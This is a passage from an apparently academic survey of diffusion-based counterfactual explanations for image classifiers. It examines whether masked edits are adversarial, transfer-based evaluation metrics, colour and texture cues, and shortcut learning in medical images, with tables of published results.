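The complement of a 10% mask covers 90% of the image, about twice as much as the bridge can handle. One could divide it into three masks, each covering 30% of the image, and edit them separately. If any of these edits flipped the prediction, it would show that $A$ is unnecessary. If none did, $A$ might still be unnecessary, because editing two of the three areas together might have flipped it.

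The unguided test can also miss evidence that the classifier used. If the mask covers only a zebra's leg, the bridge may paint new stripes there because the rest of the body is striped. The label would then stay the same even if the classifier had relied on the leg.

Twenty seeds are enough to detect only large differences. A flip rate near 90% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between two regions could easily be due to chance. Testing $A$ and five comparison regions with 20 seeds each would take 12,000 evaluations of the bridge for one photograph at one guidance scale, compared with 100 for a single edit.

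## Whether local edits are less adversarial

When edits inside almost any mask flip the prediction, as in the random-mask experiment, either the classifier $f$ can use evidence from many parts of an animal or some of the flips are adversarial. An adversarial flip depends on a peculiarity of one network, and a viewer learns little from it about what the classifier learned. To tell which has happened, one can show the edited image to people and to a separately trained classifier $g$.

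If people and $g$ both classify the new content as the target class, the flip is not adversarial. If neither does, the flip probably comes from a peculiarity of $f$. If $g$'s prediction flips but people see nothing new, the two networks probably rely on the same cue, which people cannot see. If people see the target class but $g$'s prediction does not flip, the edit may have only just crossed $f$'s decision boundary.

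Suppose a classifier has learned a shortcut and predicts "smiling" from a copyright tag, and an edit changes the prediction by removing the tag. Nothing relevant to smiling has changed, so the edit fits the definition of an adversarial example, but it also reveals the shortcut, which is what someone checking the classifier wants to find. For such edits, it matters more whether people can see what changed.

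### Why a mask alone gives no protection

A mask limits where pixels change but not how they change. Let $h$ be the gradient of $\log f(y \mid x) - \log f(a \mid x)$, where $y$ is the target class and $a$ the original one, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which this difference must rise for the prediction to flip. If an attack changes each pixel value inside the region $R$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the difference rises by at most about $\varepsilon\sum_{i\in R}|h_i|$. A flip therefore needs

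$$\varepsilon \;\geq\; \frac{\Delta}{\sum_{i\in R}|h_i|}.$$

If the classifier's gradient is spread evenly across the image, an edit confined to 10% of the pixels must change each one ten times as much as a whole-image edit would to flip the prediction. If the whole-image edit needs a change of 1 brightness level out of 255, the confined edit needs 10 levels, or about 4% of the range, which is easy to miss in fur or grass.

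A mask computed from the classifier's gradient makes the attack easier because it selects the pixels with the largest $|h_i|$. If the top 10% of pixels account for half of $\sum_i |h_i|$, the change per pixel only has to double. MaskDiME chooses its masks this way, so they cover the pixels where an adversarial pattern needs the smallest change.

Sobieski and colleagues' settings for RCSB suggest that small regions need stronger guidance. They used a guidance scale of 3 for regions covering 10% of the image and 1.5 for regions covering 20% and 30%. Even so, edits to the smallest regions flipped the classifier's prediction for the fewest zebra and sorrel images. In another test with 10% regions, raising the scale from 3 to 4 increased the flip rate from 95.8% to 97.2% but worsened the FID from 10.1 to 11.7.

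A visible change can still be adversarial, even though a larger change per pixel is easier to see. An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous pattern, such as a printed sticker, that an attacker adds to a scene to make a classifier give a chosen output. Everything outside the patch stays the same, so the patched image satisfies the region constraint. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on adversarial examples, lists a 2023 method by Lin, Chu and colleagues that uses a diffusion model to make natural-looking patches that mislead object detectors.

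Even a perfect model of natural images would not prevent adversarial edits, and restricting the edit to a small region could make them more common. Suppose the mask covers a zebra's legs and the target class is "sorrel". Because the rest of the animal is striped, perhaps only 1 in 10,000 natural fillings shows a sorrel's brown legs, and the rest show striped legs. If the classifier predicts "sorrel" for 90% of the images with brown legs and, by mistake, for 0.1% of those with striped legs, then 10,000 fillings produce about 0.9 meaningful flips and 10 mistakes. A counterfactual drawn at random from these flips would be a misclassified zebra about eleven times out of twelve.

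If the whole image could change, the sampler could draw complete sorrels, and mistakes would be about as rare as among the classifier's ordinary "sorrel" predictions. The numbers in this example are invented, and real methods follow gradients instead of sampling exactly. Still, the example shows that fixing the surroundings can make meaningful edits rarer relative to adversarial ones.

### What the generative model contributes

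Protection has to come from the way a method generates the new content. ACE and RCSB compute the classifier's gradient on a denoised image and carry it back through the denoising network. For a noisy image $x_t = x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$ and an ideal network, this amounts to

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log f(y\mid \hat{x}_0) \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t]\;\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\log f(y\mid\hat{x}_0).$$

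The covariance describes how the clean images that could have led to $x_t$ differ from one another. These images differ very little in faint, noise-like patterns, so multiplying the gradient by the covariance removes most of those patterns. Plausible faces do differ in the corners of the mouth, so the part of the gradient that pushes towards a smile remains. Bender and colleagues likewise write that this step suppresses the part of the gradient that does not fit natural images. DiME skips this step and divides by a constant instead, so it relies on later denoising to remove the noise-like part.

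Applying the strongest guidance early, as RCSB does, also helps because the network redraws the region many times afterwards.

Jeanneret and colleagues found some evidence that ACE's diffusion filter matters more than its choice of attack. When they replaced projected gradient descent with plain gradient descent or the Carlini–Wagner attack, the method still produced meaningful changes through the filter, although both alternatives needed twice as many iterations.

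The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of the generative model against that of the mask. They used synthetic images of a square on a plain background whose brightness predicted the label during training, and removed components of their method, SCE, one at a time. In the table, the non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that carry over to a second classifier, and the gain is the share of errors that retraining removed.

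| Version of SCE | Flip rate (%) | Non-adversarial rate (%) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Mask and L1 penalty, no generative model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 32.8 |
| Generative model, no mask or L1 penalty | 100.0 | 93.6 | 68.7 |

When the generative model was removed but the mask and the penalty were kept, more than half of the flips failed to transfer. Removing the mask and the penalty instead lowered the non-adversarial rate by only 2.5 points. It also cut the gain from 93.4% to 68.7%, which suggests that restricting the edit made the explanations more useful in some way other than making them less adversarial. The test used one classifier on very simple images, and it removed the mask and the penalty together, so it cannot separate their effects.

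A generative model also gives only limited protection against adversarial edits. Bender and colleagues note that a classifier can respond erratically even to realistic changes, so an edit may look like a natural photograph and still exploit a local quirk of the classifier. Strong guidance can also override the generative model. When Oueslati and colleagues increased the guidance from 0.03 to 0.1 in a latent version of Augustin and colleagues' method, unnatural white patches appeared on the faces. As the flip rate approached 100%, the sFID rose above 24, compared with 11.65 at their chosen setting of 0.04. Masking could weaken the protection if a smaller region needs stronger guidance.

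The diffusion model's training data also affect whether its outputs are adversarial. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) describes training a diffusion model on images that include adversarial ones. A classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell in direct proportion to the share of adversarial images in the training set. Such a model produces adversarial images during ordinary denoising, without guidance from a classifier.

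### The non-adversarial rate

In 2025, Bender and colleagues proposed measuring how often a flip carries over to another network:

$$\text{non-adversarial rate}=\frac{\text{number of edits that flip both } f \text{ and } g}{\text{number of edits that flip } f}.$$

They obtain $g$ by distillation, training a new network from different random weights to reproduce the outputs of $f$. The copy should learn the same general strategy, including any shortcuts, but not the peculiarities of $f$'s weights. An edit that removes a copyright tag can therefore count as non-adversarial if both networks rely on the tag.

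The tested methods are DiME, which has no mask, and three others that derive masks during or after the edit. ResNet-18 is a standard convolutional network, unlike the vision transformer. Each cell gives the non-adversarial rate and, in brackets, the flip rate, both in percent.

| Classifier | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | 91.0 (100.0) | 78.0 (100.0) | 98.0 (99.0) | 92.6 (81.0) |
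| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 64.1 (92.0) | 52.3 (75.0) | 80.4 (51.0) | 97.8 (91.0) |
| Smile with planted tag, ResNet-18 | 12.4 (88.5) | 14.8 (57.5) | 55.9 (34.0) | 100.0 (94.0) |
| Smile with planted tag, vision transformer | 15.6 (90.0) | 10.7 (75.0) | 54.6 (59.0) | 63.9 (66.5) |
| Synthetic squares, ResNet-18 | 28.4 (31.9) | 36.7 (24.0) | 100.0 (3.4) | 96.1 (100.0) |
| Tissue images, ResNet-18 | 44.6 (93.0) | 60.0 (77.5) | 29.2 (56.5) | 100.0 (53.0) |

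For the ResNet-18 trained on photographs with a planted tag, about seven in eight of DiME's flips did not carry over to the copy.

The results do not consistently support the idea that masks make edits less adversarial. FastDiME is close to DiME with moving masks, although it also estimates the clean image differently. Its non-adversarial rate was higher than DiME's for three of the six classifiers and lower for the other three. ACE had a higher rate than DiME for five of the six, but it also backpropagates the gradient through its diffusion filter, so its mask may not be the reason.

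The rate covers only successful flips, so a method can score well by flipping only the easiest images. ACE's 100% on the squares is based on the 3.4% of images that it flipped. SCE also has an advantage in this test because it follows the gradients of a smoothed, distilled copy of $f$ and stops only once $f$ itself has flipped. Its successful edits have therefore already worked on one other network. This is a sensible safeguard against adversarial edits, but it makes SCE's high scores weak evidence about its mask.

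Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use the rate again in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* to evaluate DiDAE, a method with no mask. DiDAE uses a frozen pretrained network such as CLIP to turn the image into a list of features, changes one of them, and generates a new image with a diffusion decoder. They compare it with methods including DAE, which also has no mask but changes many features at once along a single direction. Neither DiDAE nor DAE uses the classifier's pixel gradients.

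Besides the non-adversarial rate, the 2026 paper reports the share of all images for which the edit flips both networks' predictions. Restricting a method to easy cases cannot raise this share. For the 2025 results, it is the product of the two rates in the previous table.

| Share of images that flip both networks (%) | Squares, 2025 | Squares, 2026 | Blond hair, 2025 | Blond hair, 2026 | Tissue, 2025 | Tissue, 2026 |
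|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 9.1 | 8.0 | 59.0 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| FastDiME | 8.8 | 6.9 | 39.2 | 8.4 | 46.5 | 34.6 |
| ACE | 3.4 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| SCE | 96.1 | 92.1 | 89.0 | 96.5 | 53.0 | 43.0 |
| DAE | – | 0.0 | – | 53.6 | – | 41.8 |
| DiDAE | – | 81.9 | – | 58.9 | – | 58.3 |

The two blond hair columns report results for different classifiers. In 2026, the training data linked hair colour to gender in 98% of the photographs, so the classifier could use gender as a shortcut. On that task, both unmasked methods did better than ACE and FastDiME, and DAE's non-adversarial rate was 95.4%. An edit can therefore transfer well even if it changes the whole picture. On the squares, however, DAE flipped no images.

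Some of these numbers depend heavily on the set-up. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), an earlier version of the same work, reports a share of 36.0% for SCE on the squares, compared with 92.1% in the later paper. The later paper uses the more confident of two attempts for each image. If the earlier one averaged over two attempts, switching to the more confident attempt could at most double the share, to 72%, so something else must also differ. For the tissue images, FastDiME had a higher non-adversarial rate than DiME in 2025 (60.0% compared with 44.6%) but a lower one in 2026 (38.4% compared with 53.2%).

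Neither benchmark includes RCSB, MaskDiME, FiRe or CLEAR. Sobieski and colleagues evaluate RCSB with FID, sFID, S³, COUT and the flip rate. None of these metrics depends on whether a second classifier flips, and an invisible adversarial pattern would hardly change FID. Methods that accept a region chosen in advance therefore have no reported non-adversarial rate, although the claim about local edits matters most for them.

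C-VCE comes closer to a transfer test, because its new content comes from a concept layer and a separate classifier evaluates the result. But that classifier's gradient also determines the mask, so the evaluation is not fully independent of the edit.

### The same tools in the hands of an attacker

Researchers also use guided diffusion to make adversarial images on purpose. According to *Deceptive Diffusion*, a 2023 method called AdvDiffuser adds an adversarial perturbation at every denoising step of an existing diffusion model. *AdvDiff* (2023) builds adversarial guidance into a conditional diffusion model, which generates images of a requested class. *NatADiff* (2025) produces natural adversarial images.

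The difference from a counterfactual method is small when written down. With guidance scale $s$, the two kinds of method aim roughly at

$$\underbrace{p(x)\,f(y\mid x)^s}_{\text{counterfactual}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{p(x\mid a)\,f(y\mid x)^s}_{\text{adversarial image}}.$$

An adversarial attacker and a counterfactual method both look for natural images that the classifier assigns to $y$. The attacker also requires that the image still show class $a$. A counterfactual method usually has no term that excludes images still showing $a$, so it can produce one by accident.

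A mask can be used to explain a classifier or to attack it. To explain a decision about a jay, one might let the bird change and keep the background fixed. An attacker could keep the bird fixed and change the background, so that people would still see a jay while the classifier predicted something else. Both could use the same sampler and enforce the mask in the same way. A realistic result and an exact mask are therefore not evidence that an edit is a good explanation.

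### When transfer misleads

Two networks trained on the same data can rely on the same invisible pattern. A universal adversarial pattern, which changes the predictions of many classifiers on many images, would therefore pass the transfer test. In 2026, Bender and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and showed every method's edits to sixteen randomly chosen faces. SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5% for blond hair, but it often added masks and textures that made the faces look unlike real photographs.

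They give more weight to the gain, since an edit without meaningful content should not help the retrained classifier. For blond hair, DiDAE had a lower non-adversarial rate (82.7%) than SCE but a higher gain (35.5% compared with 23.4%). DAE had a non-adversarial rate of 95.4% but a gain of only 5.0%. A high non-adversarial rate is therefore not enough to make an explanation useful, though the gain also depends on other factors, such as whether each edit changes one feature or several.

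The test can also reject good explanations. If a classifier uses both hair colour and gender, changing only the hair colour leaves gender supporting the original class. The edited image then lies near the decision boundary, where $f$ and its copy are most likely to disagree. Bender and colleagues compare the outcome to a coin toss. Small, precise edits may therefore receive a low non-adversarial rate, which is a particular problem for edits confined to a region.

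Jeanneret and colleagues tested two of ACE's edits more directly by recreating them in real life. Many of the edits from "young" to "old" had added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed. Edits towards "smiling" had raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence.

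A new photograph contains none of the pixel patterns that the attack created, so these flips cannot depend on them. The check covered very few people and works only for changes that someone can stage. But it identifies real shortcuts, which a test based only on whether people see a smile would have labeled adversarial.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the claim would use one sampler with masks of several sizes and measure transfer at each size. Each photograph could receive nested masks covering 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the image. RCSB cannot handle the full range, but DDRM or RePaint could, because their diffusion model generates whole images.

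Every edit should stop at the same probability for the target class, such as 0.9. Otherwise, edits to larger regions might transfer better only because they go further past the decision boundary. The comparison should also include only photographs whose predicted class flips at every mask size, since edits to small regions may succeed only on easy images. The photographs should be new to all the classifiers, whereas Sobieski and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet's training set.

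It would be better to evaluate the edits with several judges than with one: a distilled copy of $f$, a classifier with a different architecture trained on the original labels, and people who see the edited image without knowing the target class. Repeating the edits with an ordinary adversarial attack inside the same masks would show how much the generative model helps prevent adversarial edits. If the non-adversarial rate rose as the masks shrank, local edits would be less adversarial. If the rate stayed constant across mask sizes with the generative model and was low without it, the benefit would come from the generative model.

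A smaller version would need almost no new computation. Sobieski and colleagues edited about 2,000 images per pair of classes with regions of 20% and 30%, using the same guidance scale and starting time for both sizes. They also applied RCSB to several other classifiers, including two robust ones and CLIP, but made new edits for each. Running those classifiers on the edits made for the ResNet50 would give a transfer rate for each region size. At a rate near 90%, 2,000 images give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference of three points. The edits in 10% regions could not be included, because their guidance was twice as strong.

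## Colour, texture and other cues spread across the image

A region constraint works best for cues with a definite location in the image, such as a bird's head. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which describes an earlier counterfactual method based on a generative network, points out that heatmaps cannot properly show attributes without a definite location, such as size and colour. It proposes counterfactual images as a solution because they can show these attributes changing. Restricting the changes to a mask loses part of this advantage, and how much depends on the cue.

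Some colours and textures belong to one object, so a region that covers the object can show the whole change. Sobieski and colleagues, for example, turned an image of a tench, a greenish-brown fish, into one of a goldfish. Other textures repeat over a whole animal or scene. If an edit adds stripes only to a horse's hindquarters, the viewer learns that stripes matter, but not whether the classifier usually relies on stripes there or on the whole body.

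Brightness, colour cast and sharpness can also be properties of the whole image. A masked edit may be unable to change them enough to flip the prediction. If it does flip the prediction, it has to concentrate the change in one place, where it can look like something else.

### A classifier that measures brightness

Suppose a classifier computes the mean brightness of an image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and predicts "day" if the mean is above 0.55 and "night" otherwise. The factual image is a uniform grey of 0.40. Without a mask, an edit can change the prediction to "day" by raising every pixel by slightly more than 0.15. The viewer sees the same picture, only lighter, and can guess what the classifier measures.

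If only a share $a$ of the pixels may change, their average brightness must reach

$$b = 0.40 + \frac{0.15}{a}.$$

A region covering 10% of the image would need a brightness $b$ of 1.90, which is impossible. Even making it completely white would raise the image's mean only to 0.46. A region must cover at least 25% of the image to reach the threshold, and at 25% it has to be white. At 30%, its brightness must rise to 0.90, and the viewer sees a bright patch on a grey background, perhaps a window or a lamp.

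The change inside the region would still have caused the flip. But a viewer would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier detects lamps or that this part of the image is special, when the same patch would cause the flip anywhere in the image.

An inpainting model is likely to make the misunderstanding worse, because it fills the region with content that fits the unchanged surroundings, including their lighting. A lighter version of the same wall would not match that lighting, so the model might add a lamp instead. Similarly, if a classifier responds to a blue cast, the model might paint a patch of sky or water.

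Attribution maps do not help place the mask either. For this classifier, every pixel has the same gradient, so a method that ranks pixels by gradient, as *MaskDiME* does, would rank them all equally. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies that gradient by each pixel's brightness, so in an ordinary photograph it would select the brightest areas, which have the least room to become brighter.

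ACE would probably do better because it takes its mask from a finished edit. Its attack moves every pixel by the same amount at each step, so the brightness should rise evenly. Dividing the differences by the largest one then gives about 1 everywhere, so the mask covers the whole image and the merge restores none of the original pixels. However, if a classifier relied on film grain or sensor noise across the image, ACE's diffusion filter might remove that cue along with the adversarial noise.

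### Networks that add up local evidence

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same filters at every position in an image, and many CNNs, including ResNet50, average the resulting features over the whole image before classifying it. A small region can still change this average a great deal, because a filter may respond much more strongly to one texture than to another.

In a simplified version, each position $i$ contributes evidence $e_i$ for "zebra" over "sorrel", and the network predicts "zebra" if the average is positive:

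$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

Suppose a sorrel covers 30% of the photograph and contributes −1 at each position, while the grass contributes 0. The average is −0.3. An edit then paints stripes over a third of the horse, or 10% of the image, and each striped position contributes $c$. The average becomes $-0.2 + 0.1c$, which is positive if $c$ is above 2. If the edit paints the stripes on the grass instead, the average is $-0.3 + 0.1c$, which is positive if $c$ is above 3. With $c = 4$, either edit flips the prediction.

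A small patch of the target texture can thus change such a network's prediction from many positions in the image, which would help to explain why edits inside random masks so often succeed. The viewer then sees the right texture in a location determined by the mask. With the brightness classifier, however, a small region can contribute only a limited amount because no pixel can be brighter than white.

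### How far classifiers rely on texture and colour

The best-known evidence that CNNs are biased towards texture comes from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. CNNs trained on ImageNet tended to choose the class that matched the texture, while people chose the one that matched the shape. The idea of a texture bias became widely accepted.

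Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify several problems with this test. The texture appeared in the background as well as on the object, so a network that adds up local evidence received more evidence for the texture class. The textures also contained colours and parts of outlines. People answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

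Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the patches. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 broad categories. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

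| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

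They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

Shuffling an image's patches leaves its mean colour and brightness unchanged and preserves most of its fine texture. If the ResNet50 with basic training had relied only on these cues, it would have kept nearly all its accuracy, but it kept only 27.6%. When another test removed two kinds of information at once, the networks lost almost all their accuracy if only colour remained. Overall colour is therefore rarely enough to classify an everyday photograph. The tests don't rule out that it could decide between two similar classes, because they used broad categories and mostly photographs that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence.

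Colour and texture mattered more outside everyday photography. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of satellite and aerial images. Converting the images to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy most in the satellite and aerial images, where removing colour also had a clear effect. Greyscale removes both the colour of a single spot and the tint of the whole image, so these results do not show which of the two the networks used.

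Researchers still dispute whether networks rely more on shape or on texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) objects that the accuracy lost after an alteration depends partly on how much useful information the alteration removes. Burgert and colleagues' own measurements support the objection, since their bilateral filter left 52% of the texture while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. When the 2026 paper compared blurring with grid distortion over a range where the two did similar damage, the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

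*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that the textures in the original conflict images are ambiguous even to people. Agreement about them was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.79 for the paper's own texture images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) treats conflict tests and shuffling tests as complementary, since a network's preference for one of two conflicting cues does not show that it strictly relies on that cue. For someone explaining a particular classifier, the dispute matters less than the differences between networks and types of image, which are large enough that one has to test that classifier.

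### Broad edits, local edits and the case of age

How much of the image a counterfactual changes also depends on how the method penalises change. In the brightness example, raising every pixel by 0.15 and raising 30% of them by 0.50 receive the same L1 penalty, because L1 adds up the absolute changes. L2 is based on the squared changes, which average $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ per pixel for the even rise and $0.3 \times 0.50^2 = 0.075$ for the patch. An L2 penalty therefore favours the even rise.

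Jeanneret and colleagues observed a similar difference in ACE's edits, which were more local with the L1 distance and broader with L2. They leave the choice of distance to the user because signs of age cover more of the face than a smile does.

Later methods make a similar choice through the size of the mask. *MaskDiME* and CLEAR both select at least twice as many pixels for age as for smiles. CLEAR selects even more for ImageNet, where Zeng and colleagues describe the edits as global semantic transformations. These shares are reasonable guesses about how widely the evidence is spread, but the edits cannot confirm them. If a classifier judged age partly by the softness or colour of the whole photograph, edits confined to CLEAR's 12% mask would not show it. Zeng and colleagues tested other shares only for smiles, so it is unclear how large the mask for age needs to be.

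### Attributes that change together

A classifier may also respond to attributes that often occur with the target. ACE, for instance, showed that a smile classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. A mask drawn tightly around the mouth would have prevented the counterfactuals from revealing either cue.

The usual metric counts the attributes a counterfactual changes, and a lower count is better, so it favours methods that do not reveal such cues. Jeanneret and colleagues illustrate this in their DiME paper with two hypothetical methods. One exposes every correlation the classifier has learned, and the other edits only the main feature. The second scores better, although it reveals less about the classifier.

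They propose a different score, Correlation Difference (CD). A separate network $O$ first decides which attributes are present before and after the edit. If $M_q(x)$ is the counterfactual of image $x$ for the target attribute $q$, the change in attribute $a$ is

$$\delta_a(x) = O_a(M_q(x)) - O_a(x),$$

which is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if it stays the same. Let $c^M_{qa}$ be the correlation between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$ over all successful edits, and $c_{qa}$ the correlation between the two attributes in the dataset's labels. Then

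$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_a \lvert c_{qa} - c^M_{qa}\rvert.$$

A lower score means that attributes change together in the edits much as they occur together in the dataset. If an edit can alter only the mouth, correlated attributes elsewhere stay the same, and the score should rise.

The table gives the published scores. TiME is another method that edits without a mask, using a text-to-image model.

| Method | Mask | CelebA, smile | CelebA, age | CelebA-HQ, smile | CelebA-HQ, age |
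|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | None | 2.30 | 3.27 | 1.82 | 4.29 |
| LDCE, text version | None | – | – | 1.68 | 4.02 |
| TiME | None | – | – | 2.32 | 4.29 |
| ACE, L1 | From the edit | 1.73 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 5.40 |
| ACE, L2 | From the edit | 1.56 | 2.82 | 2.21 | 4.21 |
| FastDiME | From the edit, moving | 1.91 | 3.80 | – | – |
| MaskDiME | From gradients, moving | 2.41 | 3.21 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| CLEAR | From Grad-CAM, moving | – | – | 2.28 | 4.94 |
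| ECED | From Score-CAM, fixed | – | – | 5.08 | 4.93 |
| RCSB | Fixed before the edit | 2.78 | 3.63 | 3.22 | 5.16 |

*MaskDiME* suggests that its local constraint may be why it scores higher than DiME and ACE for smiles. RCSB, whose region never moves, scores highest for smiles on CelebA. On CelebA-HQ, the three unmasked methods score between 4.02 and 4.29 for age, and every masked method except the L2 version of ACE scores higher.

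There are many exceptions. ACE and FastDiME use masks but score lower than DiME for smiles on CelebA. For age on the same dataset, MaskDiME scores slightly lower than DiME, and FastDiME, whose masks are probably looser than RCSB's, scores highest.

Two ablations that compare a method with and without a mask found opposite effects on CD. For ACE, adding the mask to the denoised edit raised CD slightly, from 1.68 to 1.73 for smiles and from 2.66 to 2.82 for age. For MaskDiME, CD was 4.20 without a mask, 2.03 with a fixed mask and 2.41 with the complete method. The unmasked version also changed about twice as many attributes as the other two, so its high CD probably reflects general damage to the image. A mask can therefore lower CD by preventing unrelated changes or raise it by blocking related ones.

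The differences between methods are also small. CelebA has 40 labelled attributes, so the gap of 0.48 between RCSB and DiME for smiles averages about 0.012 for each of the 39 correlations with other attributes. Farid and colleagues define the score slightly differently, using predicted probabilities and pairs of images, so their results for LDCE may not be strictly comparable.

A more basic problem is that CD compares the edits with the dataset, not with the classifier. If a classifier ignores an attribute that often accompanies smiling, a faithful explanation should leave that attribute unchanged, but CD penalises this. In ACE, denoising the finished attack improved CD for smiles from 3.05 to 1.68, although that stage doesn't use the classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues take this as evidence that the diffusion model has learned how attributes depend on one another. CD can therefore improve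 because of what the generator has learned, even if the edit reveals nothing more about the classifier.

### Checking for a hidden global cue

One check is to repeat the edit with masks of increasing size and plot the flip rate against the area. For the brightness classifier, a roughly uniform photograph with mean brightness $m$ needs a region covering at least

$$a_{\min} = \frac{0.55 - m}{1 - m}$$

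of the image. This is 10% for a photograph with a mean of 0.50, 25% for 0.40 and 36% for 0.30. Darker photographs would need larger regions, wherever the regions were placed. If the required area depends on a whole-image statistic in this way but hardly on the mask's position, the classifier probably uses that statistic. A local cue would produce the opposite result, with a small mask succeeding in the right place and a large one failing elsewhere.

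The published curves have only a few points. CLEAR's flip rate for smiles levelled off once the mask selected 5% of the pixels. RCSB's flip rate for zebras and sorrels rose from 94.3% to 99.5% as the region grew from 10% to 15% of the image, with a guidance scale of 3 and a starting time of 0.4. Flipping either classifier's decision doesn't seem to require changing most of the image, but a global cue could still have contributed to the decision. RCSB's main results for 10% regions can't be compared with those for larger ones here, because this test requires the same guidance at every size.

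Comparing the masked edit with an unmasked edit of the same photograph can also help show whether the classifier is responding to a cue spread across the image. If the masked edit adds a lamp and the unmasked one lightens the whole picture, brightness is the simpler explanation for the classifier's response. Averaging the change in each colour channel over many unmasked edits can reveal a consistent tint that is too faint to notice in a single image.

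An unmasked edit can also suggest that irrelevant cues matter. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested counterfactuals on artificial images of animals built from blocks. The background colour was irrelevant to the classifier's task, but the counterfactuals changed it slightly, by 0.045 on the study's scale, compared with 0.662 for the position of the legs. Even so, 21 participants mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant.

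A suspected tint or change in brightness is easy to test directly. One takes a successful masked edit $x'$, averages its difference from the factual image $x^*$ over all $n$ pixels, and adds that average to every pixel:

$$x^{\text{spread}} = x^* + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x^*_i).$$

The average is a single number for each colour channel. In the brightness example, the 30% patch becomes an even rise of 0.15, and the prediction still flips. For the tench, suppose the fish covers 15% of the photograph and its red channel rises by 0.4. The spread version raises red by 0.06 everywhere and leaves the fish greenish-brown. If the classifier still predicts "tench", the change in average colour alone did not cause the flip. The test needs one more run of the classifier and no generator, but pixels already near white or black may not be able to change by the full amount.

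Shuffling patches and removing colour can narrow down the cue further. The table shows the results expected if the classifier relied on a single cue.

| Cue | Edit in a small region | Same change spread evenly | Patches shuffled | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness | Fails unless the image is near the threshold | Flips | No effect | No effect |
| Colour cast | Fails unless the image is near the threshold | Flips | No effect | Removes the cue |
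| Fine repeated texture | Flips from many places | No flip | Little effect | Little effect if the pattern has no colour |
| Colour of one object | Flips if the region covers the object | No flip | Depends on how the object is cut up | Removes the cue |
| Shape of one part | Flips if the region covers the part | No flip | Removes the cue if the cuts cross the part | Little effect |

Real classifiers combine several cues, so the results will rarely be this clear. The alterations can also affect a classifier for reasons other than the cue they remove. Burgert and colleagues warn that shuffling creates block edges that the network may respond to, and that some networks have seen similar distortions during training. An unchanged prediction is therefore easier to interpret than a changed one. If the label stays the same in greyscale, the classifier did not need colour for that image. If the label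 changes, the cause may be the loss of colour or the unfamiliar look of a grey photograph.

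## Tests on medical images with known shortcuts

Medical images offer better test cases than everyday photographs because doctors can often name a likely shortcut in advance. With everyday photographs, it is often unclear which cue a classifier has learned. For example, a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, can be treated with a tube called a chest drain. In some datasets, most images with a drain also show a pneumothorax, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the air.

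*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that one network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. According to *RoentMod* (2025), devices such as pacemakers are often easier to detect than the disease and can affect predictions more. But images with and without a device may differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients are, so a more direct test is to change only the device and see whether the network's diagnosis changes.

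### Changing the shortcut

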